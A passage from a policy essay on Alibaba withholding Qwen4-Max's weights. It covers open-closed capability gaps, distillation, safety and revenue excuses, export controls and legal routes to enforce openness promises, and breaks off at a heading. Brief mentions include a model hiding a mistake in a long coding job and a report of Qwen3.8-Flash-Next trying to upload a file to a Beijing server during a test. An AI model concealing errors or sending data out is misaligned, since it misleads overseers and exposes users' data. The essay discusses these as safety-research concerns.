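Because the tests in the Intelligence Index change, Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. But keeping the same tests for years creates another problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once most models can pass an old test, the gap on that test shrinks, even if the better models can now do harder work. SWE-bench Verified had much the same problem with the Qwen models.

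Open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's ECI since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. Epoch AI earlier estimated three months and 7 points, so there is little sign that open models are catching up.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. From METR's data, Mozilla calculated that open models were about 4.4 months behind. The length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could handle tasks longer than open models could by a factor of

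2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

Open models were further behind on cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry compared models using a version of the ECI made up of security tests (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so closed models had passed GLM-5.3's level six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, although Moonshot had removed hacking material from that model's training.

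### Why the industry gap isn't Alibaba's gap

These estimates are little help in judging how much Alibaba withholds. Open models are three months behind on Raschka's measure largely because Moonshot openly released its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, rather than a smaller variant. If Moonshot kept its next flagship closed, the industry gap would probably widen even if Alibaba's policy stayed the same.

Hardware also limits which models a user can run. K3.1 Pro shares its base with the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, so the hospital can't replace Qwen4-35B-A3B with it on the same computer. Mozilla found that in September the best model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Someone with one graphics processor was therefore much further from the frontier than the headline estimates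 suggest.

The industry gap matters most to people who want a strong open model and don't mind who makes it. A cloud company that can't host Qwen4-Max can host K3.1 Pro, if it accepts Moonshot's terms. The gap within Qwen4 matters to people who need Qwen4 specifically, perhaps because they have built software around it or want to study it. It also matters to people whose computers can only run the small model.

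### Distillation

A lab can narrow the gap between its own models by distillation, training a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary training, a model sees only the token that actually came next in some text. A teacher can supply a probability for every token that might have come next. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

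L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and Melbourne 3 percent, while the student gives them 60, 30 and 10 percent. Using natural logarithms, L is about 0.61. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.39, if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student learns both the right answer and which wrong answers are plausible from this one example, whereas ordinary text would teach it only "Canberra".

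The student model can also train on the teacher model's finished answers, and the teacher can generate as many worked solutions as the lab will pay for. The lab can then discard solutions that fail a test, which is easy for code but hard for advice to a grieving patient. This may be one reason small models catch up quickly on coding benchmarks.

A distilled model mostly learns to handle the kinds of examples it trains on, can pick up its teacher's mistakes, and still has fewer parameters than its teacher in which to store facts. The Qwen team promised smaller models trained with the same generation of techniques as Qwen4-Max. Those techniques could have included distillation, but the promise didn't require it.

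Some of a closed flagship's abilities can reach the public through smaller models, but the lab chooses which abilities and when. Mozilla gives the example of te reo Māori, the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Alibaba therefore has little reason to distil whatever ability Qwen4-Max has in the language into a small model. A Māori broadcaster with access to enough computers could do it if Alibaba released the weights on suitable terms.

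### Which purposes a smaller model serves

For **private use**, a smaller model is often enough. The hospital needs summaries that meet a certain standard, and once the small model meets it, Qwen4-Max's extra ability adds little. Qwen4-35B-A3B is also fast enough for everyday work. 智东西 reports that a developer ran a compressed version at 123 tokens per second on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Users of open models complain about computing costs more often than quality. In the developer survey that Mozilla published, 27 percent named high computing costs as a challenge and 17 percent said that model performance wasn't good enough. But the small model might well be inadequate for help with rare diagnoses, and the hospital would then have to choose between a better model and keeping its notes in the building.

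For fine-tuning, a smaller model can be the better choice. According to Solaiman and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 405B, adjusting every weight takes about 8 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, Qwen4-35B-A3B, with its n-gram table and other extras, would need about 460 gigabytes, which fits on four of Nvidia's H200 processors. Qwen4-Max would need about 19 terabytes, or roughly 136 processors, even without its n-gram table. A company that wants a model to sort insurance claims into twenty categories has no reason to pay for that many processors. The smaller model might be the wrong choice if the claims varied a great deal, since Meta's results with Muse Wonder suggest that training carries over to unfamiliar tasks better when the base model is stronger.

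A smaller model is the worst substitute for the flagship in **safety research on frontier behaviour**. For example, a researcher might want to know whether Qwen4-Max would hide a mistake during a day-long programming job. The small model might fail at the job before it had anything to hide, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about the flagship. Researchers can still use the small model to develop methods. If they ever get the flagship's weights, they can also look for the same mechanisms in both models, which share much of their design.

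Researchers can examine other large models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and the text-only version of Qwen3.8-Max. For general questions about very capable models, these are much better substitutes than Qwen4-35B-A3B. But researchers can't learn from any open model whether Qwen4-Max in particular is safe.

**Competition between hosts** can hold down the small model's price directly, but it affects the flagship's price only indirectly. By the day after the release, *Qwen4 35B A3B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine companies selling access to Qwen4-35B-A3B, including Alibaba. Alibaba charged $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.36 per million output tokens, while Venice charged $0.04 and $0.30 but accepted only half as much text at once. Alibaba's launch price for Qwen4-Max was 25 times its price for the small model on input and 12.5 times on output, and no other host can undercut Alibaba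 on Qwen4-Max. Customers can still put some pressure on that price by sending easy requests to the small model or by moving all their work to another lab's flagship.

A smaller open model gives customers some independence from the vendor, because their copy keeps working whatever Alibaba does. How much this helps depends on what they were using before. If the hospital already runs Qwen4-35B-A3B, a price rise or a closed account won't affect it. If it relies on Qwen4-Max for work that the small model can't do, the download is only an emergency backup, and the hospital would need to find out in advance which jobs would have to stop. It might do better to keep an account with a company that hosts Qwen3.8-Max. That model is a generation older and can't read scanned letters, but it is much closer in size to Qwen4-Max, and Alibaba can't take its weights back.

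## Whether safety, revenue or law excuses withholding the flagship

Alibaba doesn't seem to have publicly explained why it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* describes the launch post in detail but gives no reason, and neither do the reports by 钛媒体, Stan and Deutscher (2026), including *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*. Three days after the launch, Eddie Wu told investors that Qwen4-Max was among the world's leading models for coding and agent work. His prepared remarks, which appear in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026), don't mention its weights.

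Strictly, Alibaba doesn't need an excuse for withholding Qwen4-Max, because it never promised to release the model's weights. But a lab that has promised to release its flagship may later want to withhold it, and will probably argue that a release would be dangerous, cost it too much money or break the law. Critics who think Alibaba's past practice obliged it to release Qwen4-Max would also have to consider whether one of these reasons applied.

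### What a valid excuse needs

A reason for withholding promised weights is a valid excuse if it meets three conditions:

1. **The pledge allowed for it.** The lab may have stated the reason as a condition, or it may be one that any reasonable developer would take for granted. Nobody expects a lab to break the law to keep its word.
2. **It applies to this model.** A general worry about powerful AI isn't enough if the lab can't connect it to the model it promised.
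3. **The lab gave it at the time.** Developers can then change their plans, and outsiders can check whether the reason is any good.

If a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the lab should withhold it whether or not it explains why. The third condition still applies, because the lab would treat people badly by leaving them to wait for a release that isn't coming. It can tell them that it has found a safety problem without publishing dangerous details.

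A valid reason for withholding the flagship can remove most of the blame for breaking a promise of openness, but the promise is still broken unless the lab stated that exception in advance.

OpenAI came close to meeting all three conditions in 2019, when it named the findings that might stop it from releasing the largest GPT-2. If its research partners had then discovered serious misuse and OpenAI had said so, few people could have complained about it withholding the model. Meta did worse with Llama 4 Behemoth. The disappointing test results were for that model, but Meta had never suggested that the release depended on them, and developers had to learn about them from newspapers.

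### Why an irreversible release raises the stakes

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model will help criminals do $10 million of damage a month, and that it would notice after one month. If the model is available only through an API, the lab can then block the criminals, so the expected damage is

0.05 × $10 million × 1 month = $0.5 million

If the lab has released the weights, the criminals keep their copies. If the model stays useful to them for two years, the expected damage is

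0.05 × $10 million × 24 months = $12 million

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits of a release, which would also last for two years. So irreversibility is a reason to learn as much as possible about a model before releasing it, but it doesn't rule out every release.

Özcan and colleagues want labs to release models in tiers for this reason, opening each one only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. They don't accept precedent or commercial pressure as reasons to release a model. By their standard, Alibaba's decision to open Qwen3.8-Max would be no reason to open Qwen4-Max. They also note that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, and that standard tests often miss the change.

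Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026 and then published its policy on openness. In that policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company proposes to widen access in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option the evidence supports.

| Who gets access | What it is for | Can the lab end the access? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders, through an API | Finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers can use the model | Yes |
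| Vetted defenders, with fine-tuning | Building tools that detect and block attacks | Yes |
| Vetted safety researchers, with access to the model's internals | Studying how the model fails | Only if the weights stay on its servers |
| The public, with monitoring | Seeing how people try to misuse the model | Yes |
| Anyone, by download | Running, studying and changing the model freely | No |

Qwen4-Max is now at the fourth of these stages. Alibaba could use what it learns there to decide on a release, but it hasn't said it is doing so.

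The policy would be a weak promise, because Thinking Machines says the stages need not end with open weights and hasn't yet settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. A lab could therefore keep its flagship behind an API permanently and still say it was following such a policy. Thinking Machines' claim that hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness wouldn't hold for the hospital that wants to keep its notes in the building. The company also has a commercial interest in that claim, because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker.

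Defenders can patch their systems and build better tools, so a model that is too dangerous to release today may be safe enough in a year. Safety is therefore usually a reason to delay a release rather than rule it out permanently, and a lab that cites safety should say what would have to change first.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Anyone with the weights can train a model's refusals away, so rather than rely on them, a lab could leave dangerous material out of the training data. Thinking Machines thinks this is promising in biology, where much dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols and experimental results that a model can't easily work out. The company cites early experiments in which researchers filtered out such documents and the models did worse on tests of harmful knowledge while keeping their other abilities. It calls the effectiveness of filtering an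 open question, because a strong enough model might work out what it never read.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology, since someone who can find and fix a flaw in a program already knows much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. Constantin reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, while the previous model had scored 33 percent. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over the previous model, 9.5 points out of 57.5.

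Moonshot's release doesn't show that the model was safe to release, since a model that passes 81 percent of a hacking test is still useful to hackers. But a lab worried about one dangerous skill does have an imperfect alternative to withholding the whole model.

Alibaba took the same precaution with Qwen4-Max. According to Stan, the company kept training data about defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba presented these steps as features of the model and didn't connect them with its decision to withhold the weights. If anything, they weaken a safety excuse, because Moonshot took similar steps and then released its model.

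### What withholding Qwen4-Max prevents

Criminals could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. In Alibaba's charts, which Stan cites secondhand, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Much hacking is also done on the command line, so someone who wanted a model for hacking seems to lose little by being unable to download Qwen4-Max.

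Thinking Machines used this kind of comparison to decide whether to release its Inkling models, asking how much danger they would add to a world that already had other open models. Its staff tested them for a wide range of harms, and four outside organisations tried to make Inkling misbehave. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, because a criminal could do the same. Even these versions were no more useful for weapons or hacking than comparable open models, so the company went ahead with the release.

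Alibaba could make several replies if it wanted to defend its decision on safety grounds.

A single benchmark doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A model can be mediocre at the command line and very good at planning a biology experiment. Qwen4-Max's results also vary a lot between tests. It scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE v1.1, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which beat it by 11 points on Terminal-Bench. Alibaba published 16 benchmark results, and Qwen4-Max came first in four.

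A better reply is that people with the weights could train the base model further for their own purposes. Alibaba measured how well several base models predict text in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, so lower is better. On texts that test knowledge, Qwen4-Max's base model scored 0.486, against 0.560 for Qwen3.8-Max's. It also did better than Kimi K3.1 Pro and two other open competitors on knowledge, code, question answering and science. A determined group could therefore perhaps fine-tune Qwen4-Max to be more capable than its Terminal-Bench score suggests. But these are Alibaba's own tests of general prediction, and a model that predicts science texts slightly better isn't necessarily more help to a terrorist.

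Alibaba could also object to the comparison itself. If every lab may release a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the ones already available, the total danger can grow without anyone ever taking a big step. Ten releases in a row, each 5 percent more dangerous than the last, would leave the public with a model that is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times as dangerous as the one they started with. This seems to me the strongest reply in principle, but it doesn't fit Qwen4-Max very well unless Alibaba can show that its model really would be a step beyond K3.1 Pro.

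On the evidence so far, withholding Qwen4-Max probably prevents little hacking, because K3.1 Pro already makes most of it possible. It is harder to tell whether withholding the model prevents harm in biology. Alibaba could find out by fine-tuning Qwen4-Max to comply with harmful requests, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, and comparing it with the open models.

### How free weights cost a lab sales

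A lab has to pay for research and training as well as for the servers that run its model. A company that hosts someone else's open model pays only for the servers. If c is the cost of processing a million tokens, F the cost of developing the model, and Q the number of millions of tokens the lab expects to sell, the lab breaks even at a price of

p = c + F/Q

Suppose a model costs $200 million to develop, the lab sells 200 trillion tokens, and processing a million tokens costs $1. The lab has to charge $2 per million tokens to break even, while a rival host, with no development cost to recover, can make a profit at $1.20. If customers move to the rival, the lab sells fewer tokens and its break-even price rises further.

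*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers that found open-weight models available to customers for 70 to 90 percent less than equally capable closed ones.

But a lab can release the weights and still limit its losses by restricting commercial hosting in the licence, as Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral did this year.

A cloud company may even gain from giving a model away, because people who download a large model need computers to run it and may rent them from the company. Developers who learn to work with Alibaba's Qwen models may also choose Alibaba's other services. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this reasoning "strategic market openness" and expects it to remain important in AI. On this account, labs open their models because it helps them compete, so they might stop when it no longer does.

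Alibaba's cloud and computing business took in 61 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent more than a year earlier, according to 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*. At the reported profit margin of 14.5 percent, it made a profit of about 8.8 billion yuan. The unit with Alibaba's AI lab and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, partly because of the cost of running the Qwen app.

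These figures can support either policy. An advocate of opening Qwen4-Max could argue that the profits come from renting out computers, and that Wu expects demand for them to exceed supply for years. An opponent could argue that a lab losing so much money needs to charge for its best work.

### What is known about Alibaba's motives

Several reports suggest that Alibaba wants to earn more from its models. In April, The Decoder wrote that the company hoped closed models would bring in more revenue from business customers, as its cloud division faced strong competition from ByteDance. That article was about Qwen3.6-Plus, and Alibaba opened most of Qwen3.8-Max four months later. 王 describes a shift in the spring towards selling tokens.

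On the November earnings call, Wu said an app without a distinctive, stronger model of its own might struggle to keep its users, and that apps built on the same model would be very easy to replace, according to 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*. This could be an argument for keeping Qwen4-Max exclusive, since Alibaba's own apps would have less to set them apart if rivals could all use it. But Wu was discussing whether apps or models would matter more in future, and he didn't apply the point to Qwen4-Max's weights, so it would be a guess to call this Alibaba's reason for withholding them.

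Bond market data don't settle the question either. Björkegren studied how American bond yields moved around the release of 23 open and 24 closed AI models. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, yields on long-term government bonds typically fell by about a tenth of a percentage point if the model was closed and rose by about as much if it was open. This might mean that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI differently, or that companies will borrow more to use them. The timing might also be a coincidence, since the method assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds.

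A lab deciding what to sell would care more about share prices. Björkegren found some sign that shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the results were too noisy to rely on. Even a clear result would show only what investors expected from open models in general.

### Why lost revenue is a poor excuse

Lost revenue usually fails the first condition. A lab that promises to release its flagship's weights knows they are worth money. Developers value the promise partly because it commits the lab to release the weights even if the model sells well, so letting the lab withdraw whenever release became expensive would leave very little of the promise.

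A small lab could be an exception if it promised its weights and then lost its main investor, so that a free release would put it out of business, a danger Alibaba does not face. Developers might well forgive the lab, especially if it explained the problem promptly and offered the weights under a licence that restricted hosting.

Revenue is a good reason not to promise openness in the first place, because training a flagship is expensive and a company is entitled to sell what it makes.

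A lab may also have more than one reason to withhold its flagship. Björkegren notes that when OpenAI became more secretive, it cited possible harm, while some observers pointed out that its models were also becoming valuable. A commercial motive doesn't make the danger less real, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask for test results before they accept a safety excuse.

### China's draft export controls

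A law can be a strong excuse for withholding the flagship, but the lab should still be able to show that the law covers the model and that the lab applied for any permission it needed.

On 16 October 2026, a month before the launch of Qwen4-Max, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover giving foreigners access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

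The draft would therefore make it slightly easier to sell a restricted model abroad through an API than to publish its weights. Alibaba could keep distributing Qwen3.8-Max, which is already public, but it might need a licence to publish Qwen4-Max if that model fell within one of the listed technologies. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

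None of this amounts to a ban on open weights. Moonshot, under the same government, published K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft came out. Paperwork might explain a delay of a few weeks, but a lab citing the draft to excuse keeping a model closed permanently would need to say that it had applied for a licence and been refused.

Officials may have privately asked Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed, and the company may be unable to talk about it. There is no public evidence of this. A lab in that position would have a good excuse for its silence as well as for withholding the model, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

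### American pressure on Chinese open models

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House of Representatives committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, capable and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and said removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reported.

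According to Stan, the AI company Cohere said in October that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. The hospital could guard against such uploads by running its model on a computer with no internet connection.

The chairs' recommendations concern who may use Chinese models in the United States and wouldn't stop Alibaba from publishing one, though Alibaba has less to gain from releasing weights if American customers stay away. Keeping a model closed would also do little to reassure these critics, because customers would then have to send their data to Alibaba. The chairs' report came out four days after Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights, and two weeks later Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B for anyone to download, including Americans.

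## What can hold a lab to an openness promise

If Alibaba never released another Qwen4 model, developers could fairly say it had broken its November promise, but they would have little chance of enforcing it in court. A lab's announcement is rarely a contract, and other legal claims require evidence that most developers don't have, such as evidence of a large loss or that the lab was lying.

The best-known attempt to hold a lab to its founding promises is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It failed in May 2026 because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Competition has probably done more than the law to bring about releases, though this is hard to prove and competition doesn't always lead to a release.

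### Why a blog post is seldom a contract

In American and English law, a contract usually needs an offer, an acceptance and "consideration", meaning each side gives something in return for what it gets. A developer who reads a launch post has given nothing in return. Courts also tend to treat public announcements as news or advertising rather than offers.

Courts sometimes enforce a promise made to the public. In 1891 an English company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its "smoke ball" as directed and still caught influenza. It said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show that it was sincere. Louisa Carlill used the ball, fell ill, sued, and won her £100. The company had asked readers to do something specific and told them what they would get for it. A lab that writes "we will open-source smaller models" asks for nothing in return. It would come close to the smoke ball offer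 if it wrote, "Anyone who spends $10,000 on our API this year will get the weights in January."

Paying customers do have a contract with the lab, but it usually uses the lab's standard terms, which often state that they are the whole agreement. If the hospital's plans depended on future weights, it would need to ask Alibaba to put the promise in the contract.

A company can bind itself to openness, as Trolltech did with Qt, a toolkit for building the windows and buttons of computer programs. In 1998 Trolltech signed an agreement with KDE, a free-software project that relied on Qt, and the two set up a foundation. If the company goes more than 12 months without publishing a free version, the foundation may release Qt under a very permissive licence. The agreement has survived several changes in Qt's ownership.

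An AI lab would have to do more, because the foundation already has Qt's code, whereas outsiders don't have the weights of an unreleased model. The lab could deposit a copy of the weights with a trustee, with instructions to publish them on a certain date. Neither Alibaba nor Meta seems to have done anything like this.

### Claims that don't need a contract

**Promissory estoppel** lets an American court enforce some promises made without anything given in return. The person suing must show that the lab made a clear promise and should have expected people to act on it, that she reasonably did so, and that only enforcement would avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy to what justice requires.

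Suppose a startup spent $300,000 on servers after Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months. If the startup could resell them for $200,000, a court might award it the $100,000 it lost, but would be much less likely to order xAI to publish the weights. xAI could reply that nobody should spend that much because of a social media post, and that the servers can run other companies' models. The second point is strong because most open models run on the same hardware, so few developers lose much money when a particular model isn't released.

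**Consumer-protection law** covers deceptive claims. The US Federal Trade Commission asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Only the government can enforce the federal rule, but many states let customers sue under similar laws. To sue in California, a customer must have lost money or property. Someone who bought a year of API access because the lab promised to release the weights might qualify, but someone who was just waiting for a free download probably wouldn't.

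A broken promise to release a model isn't deceptive if the lab meant it at the time and changed its mind later. Deception is easier to prove when the statement was false from the start, for example if a lab advertises a model as "open source" while its licence forbids commercial use.

**Securities law** protects investors, but someone who bought shares must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, that it knew this or was reckless, and that the statement caused a loss. American law also protects many statements about the future if the company attaches meaningful warnings. Alibaba and Meta both have shares traded in New York, so an investor could try to bring a claim. But investors might be pleased that a company is keeping a valuable model to itself, and if the share price rises, they have no loss to claim.

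| Route | Who can bring it | Main difficulty with a promise of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the contract | Readers of a blog post give nothing in return |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on the promise | Vague promises and small losses |
| Consumer protection | Regulators and, in many states, customers | A change of mind isn't a lie |
| Securities law | Regulators, and investors who bought or sold shares | Withholding a model may not hurt the share price |
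| Charity law | The state attorney general and sometimes donors | Most labs aren't charities |

These rules are mainly American. A developer who wanted to sue Alibaba or Moonshot would also need a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese company.

### "When applicable"

Musk's case against OpenAI relied mostly on charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Musk gave it about $38 million. Its certificate of incorporation, included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), commits it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

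The last two words limit the commitment without explaining when it applies or who decides. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't apply to a dangerous model, or to one whose sales pay for further research, while Musk could argue that it applies whenever a release would benefit the public. A critic therefore has to show that releasing a particular model would benefit the public before accusing OpenAI of breaking its word.

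The clause would be weak even without those words. "Seek to" requires only an effort, and "technology" needn't mean the weights of the best model. OpenAI could point to Whisper and gpt-oss as technology it has opened.

The same certificate is much firmer about money. It states that the corporation was not founded for anyone's private gain, and it dedicates the corporation's property "irrevocably" to its purposes. OpenAI was also firmer about openness when it told the US tax authority in 2016 that it would share its software under open-source licences, according to the Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. That commitment was still general and specified no model or date.

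### Which of Musk's claims concerned openness

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He claimed that a founding agreement required OpenAI to make its code open to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2024). OpenAI's lawyers called the allegations fictitious, Fortune (2024) reported. Musk withdrew that suit, filed a new one in federal court in August, and expanded it to 26 claims in November.

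In the federal case, openness mattered most to the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. A donor can create such a trust by giving property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. Musk said he had donated on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it stay a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations weren't specific enough to create a trust, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported.

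Even if Musk had won his lawsuit, OpenAI might not have had to release a model. The four parts of his request for a preliminary injunction concerned OpenAI's investors, its directors, its conversion to a for-profit company and self-dealing. None would have required OpenAI to publish weights. In January 2026 he sought more than $100 billion for himself.

In April he changed course and asked the court to make OpenAI honour its "original charter commitments" and to supervise its future product releases. OpenAI (2026) objected that a judge would have to police its business decisions indefinitely. This request came closest to asking for openness, but the judge would still have had to work out what "when applicable" meant.

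### How the court ruled

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction in March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she found no contract or gift document beyond a set of emails and called Musk's chance of success a "toss-up". She quoted the open-source clause when discussing the public interest but didn't interpret its last two words.

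The emails, as she described them, were better evidence about nonprofit status than about openness. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. She didn't mention any email in which Musk made his funding conditional on open source.

In January 2026 she sent the case to a jury, although she thought the evidence was unclear. She cited a private note that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had written in 2017 about claiming to be committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) Anyone accusing a lab of deception over a promise to release weights would want a similar note about that promise, and would probably have to sue before seeing one.

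Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Fortune, 2026). That left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. On 18 May, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

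The American Bazaar reports that the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021, depending on the claim. The first is exactly three years before Musk filed the federal suit. By that date, OpenAI had been selling GPT-3 through an API for more than a year without releasing its weights. Someone who thinks a lab has abandoned its founding promises risks missing the deadline to sue if they wait.

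The jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so the trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had promised openness or broken its word. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a University of Western Australia commentary, predicts that the court will consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, he would probably need a new trial to get a ruling on openness.

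Musk's suit got as far as it did because he was a donor. The judge accepted that donors may be able to enforce the terms of a charitable gift, but she dismissed the claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf. The California Attorney General (2025), who has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, declined to join the suit. A developer who wanted the weights of GPT-4 couldn't have brought this case. The case is also a poor model for suing Alibaba, Meta or Mistral, which are businesses with shareholders rather than charities with donors.

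### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act doesn't oblige a lab to keep a promise of openness, though it slightly eases the legal requirements for some open releases. It imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and lifts some of them for free and open-source models. As Constantin noted, the exemption covers only part of Article 53, which contains the basic duties. A separate article lifts the duty to appoint a representative.

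| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
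| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Doesn't apply | Applies |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use, limit the number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Qwen4-35B-A3B could qualify because its licence is Apache 2.0. Qwen3.8-Max and Mistral Large 4 probably wouldn't, because their licences require some hosting companies to get a separate agreement.

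The copyright and training-data duties still apply because a developer can publish a model's weights without revealing its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk because a licence doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, and because the developer can't easily fix a problem once people have downloaded the weights.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number is

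operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for both Qwen4 models, the estimates would be

Qwen4-35B-A3B: 6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²³

Qwen4-Max: 6 × 71 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵

On this rough estimate, the small model is at about a fifteenth of the threshold and the flagship is about 50 percent above it. Alibaba could avoid some paperwork by opening the small model under Apache 2.0, but it would have to meet the full set of duties for Qwen4-Max in the EU whether it sold access or gave the weights away. So the exemption gives a lab a modest reason to open its smaller models and no reason to open its flagship.

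### How well labs have kept other voluntary commitments

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies starting in 2023. They wrote a detailed scoring guide and judged each company by its public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

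The low marks partly reflect secrecy, since a company with excellent security that never discussed it in public would also have scored zero. Even so, companies that had made these pledges to the White House often didn't show that they were keeping them.

None of the eight commitments was a promise to release weights. The closest was the security commitment, which was about keeping unreleased weights from getting out. The study therefore doesn't measure how often labs keep openness promises. Those promises are also much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a file is on Hugging Face, while outsiders can rarely inspect a company's security.

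### Pressure from developers and rivals

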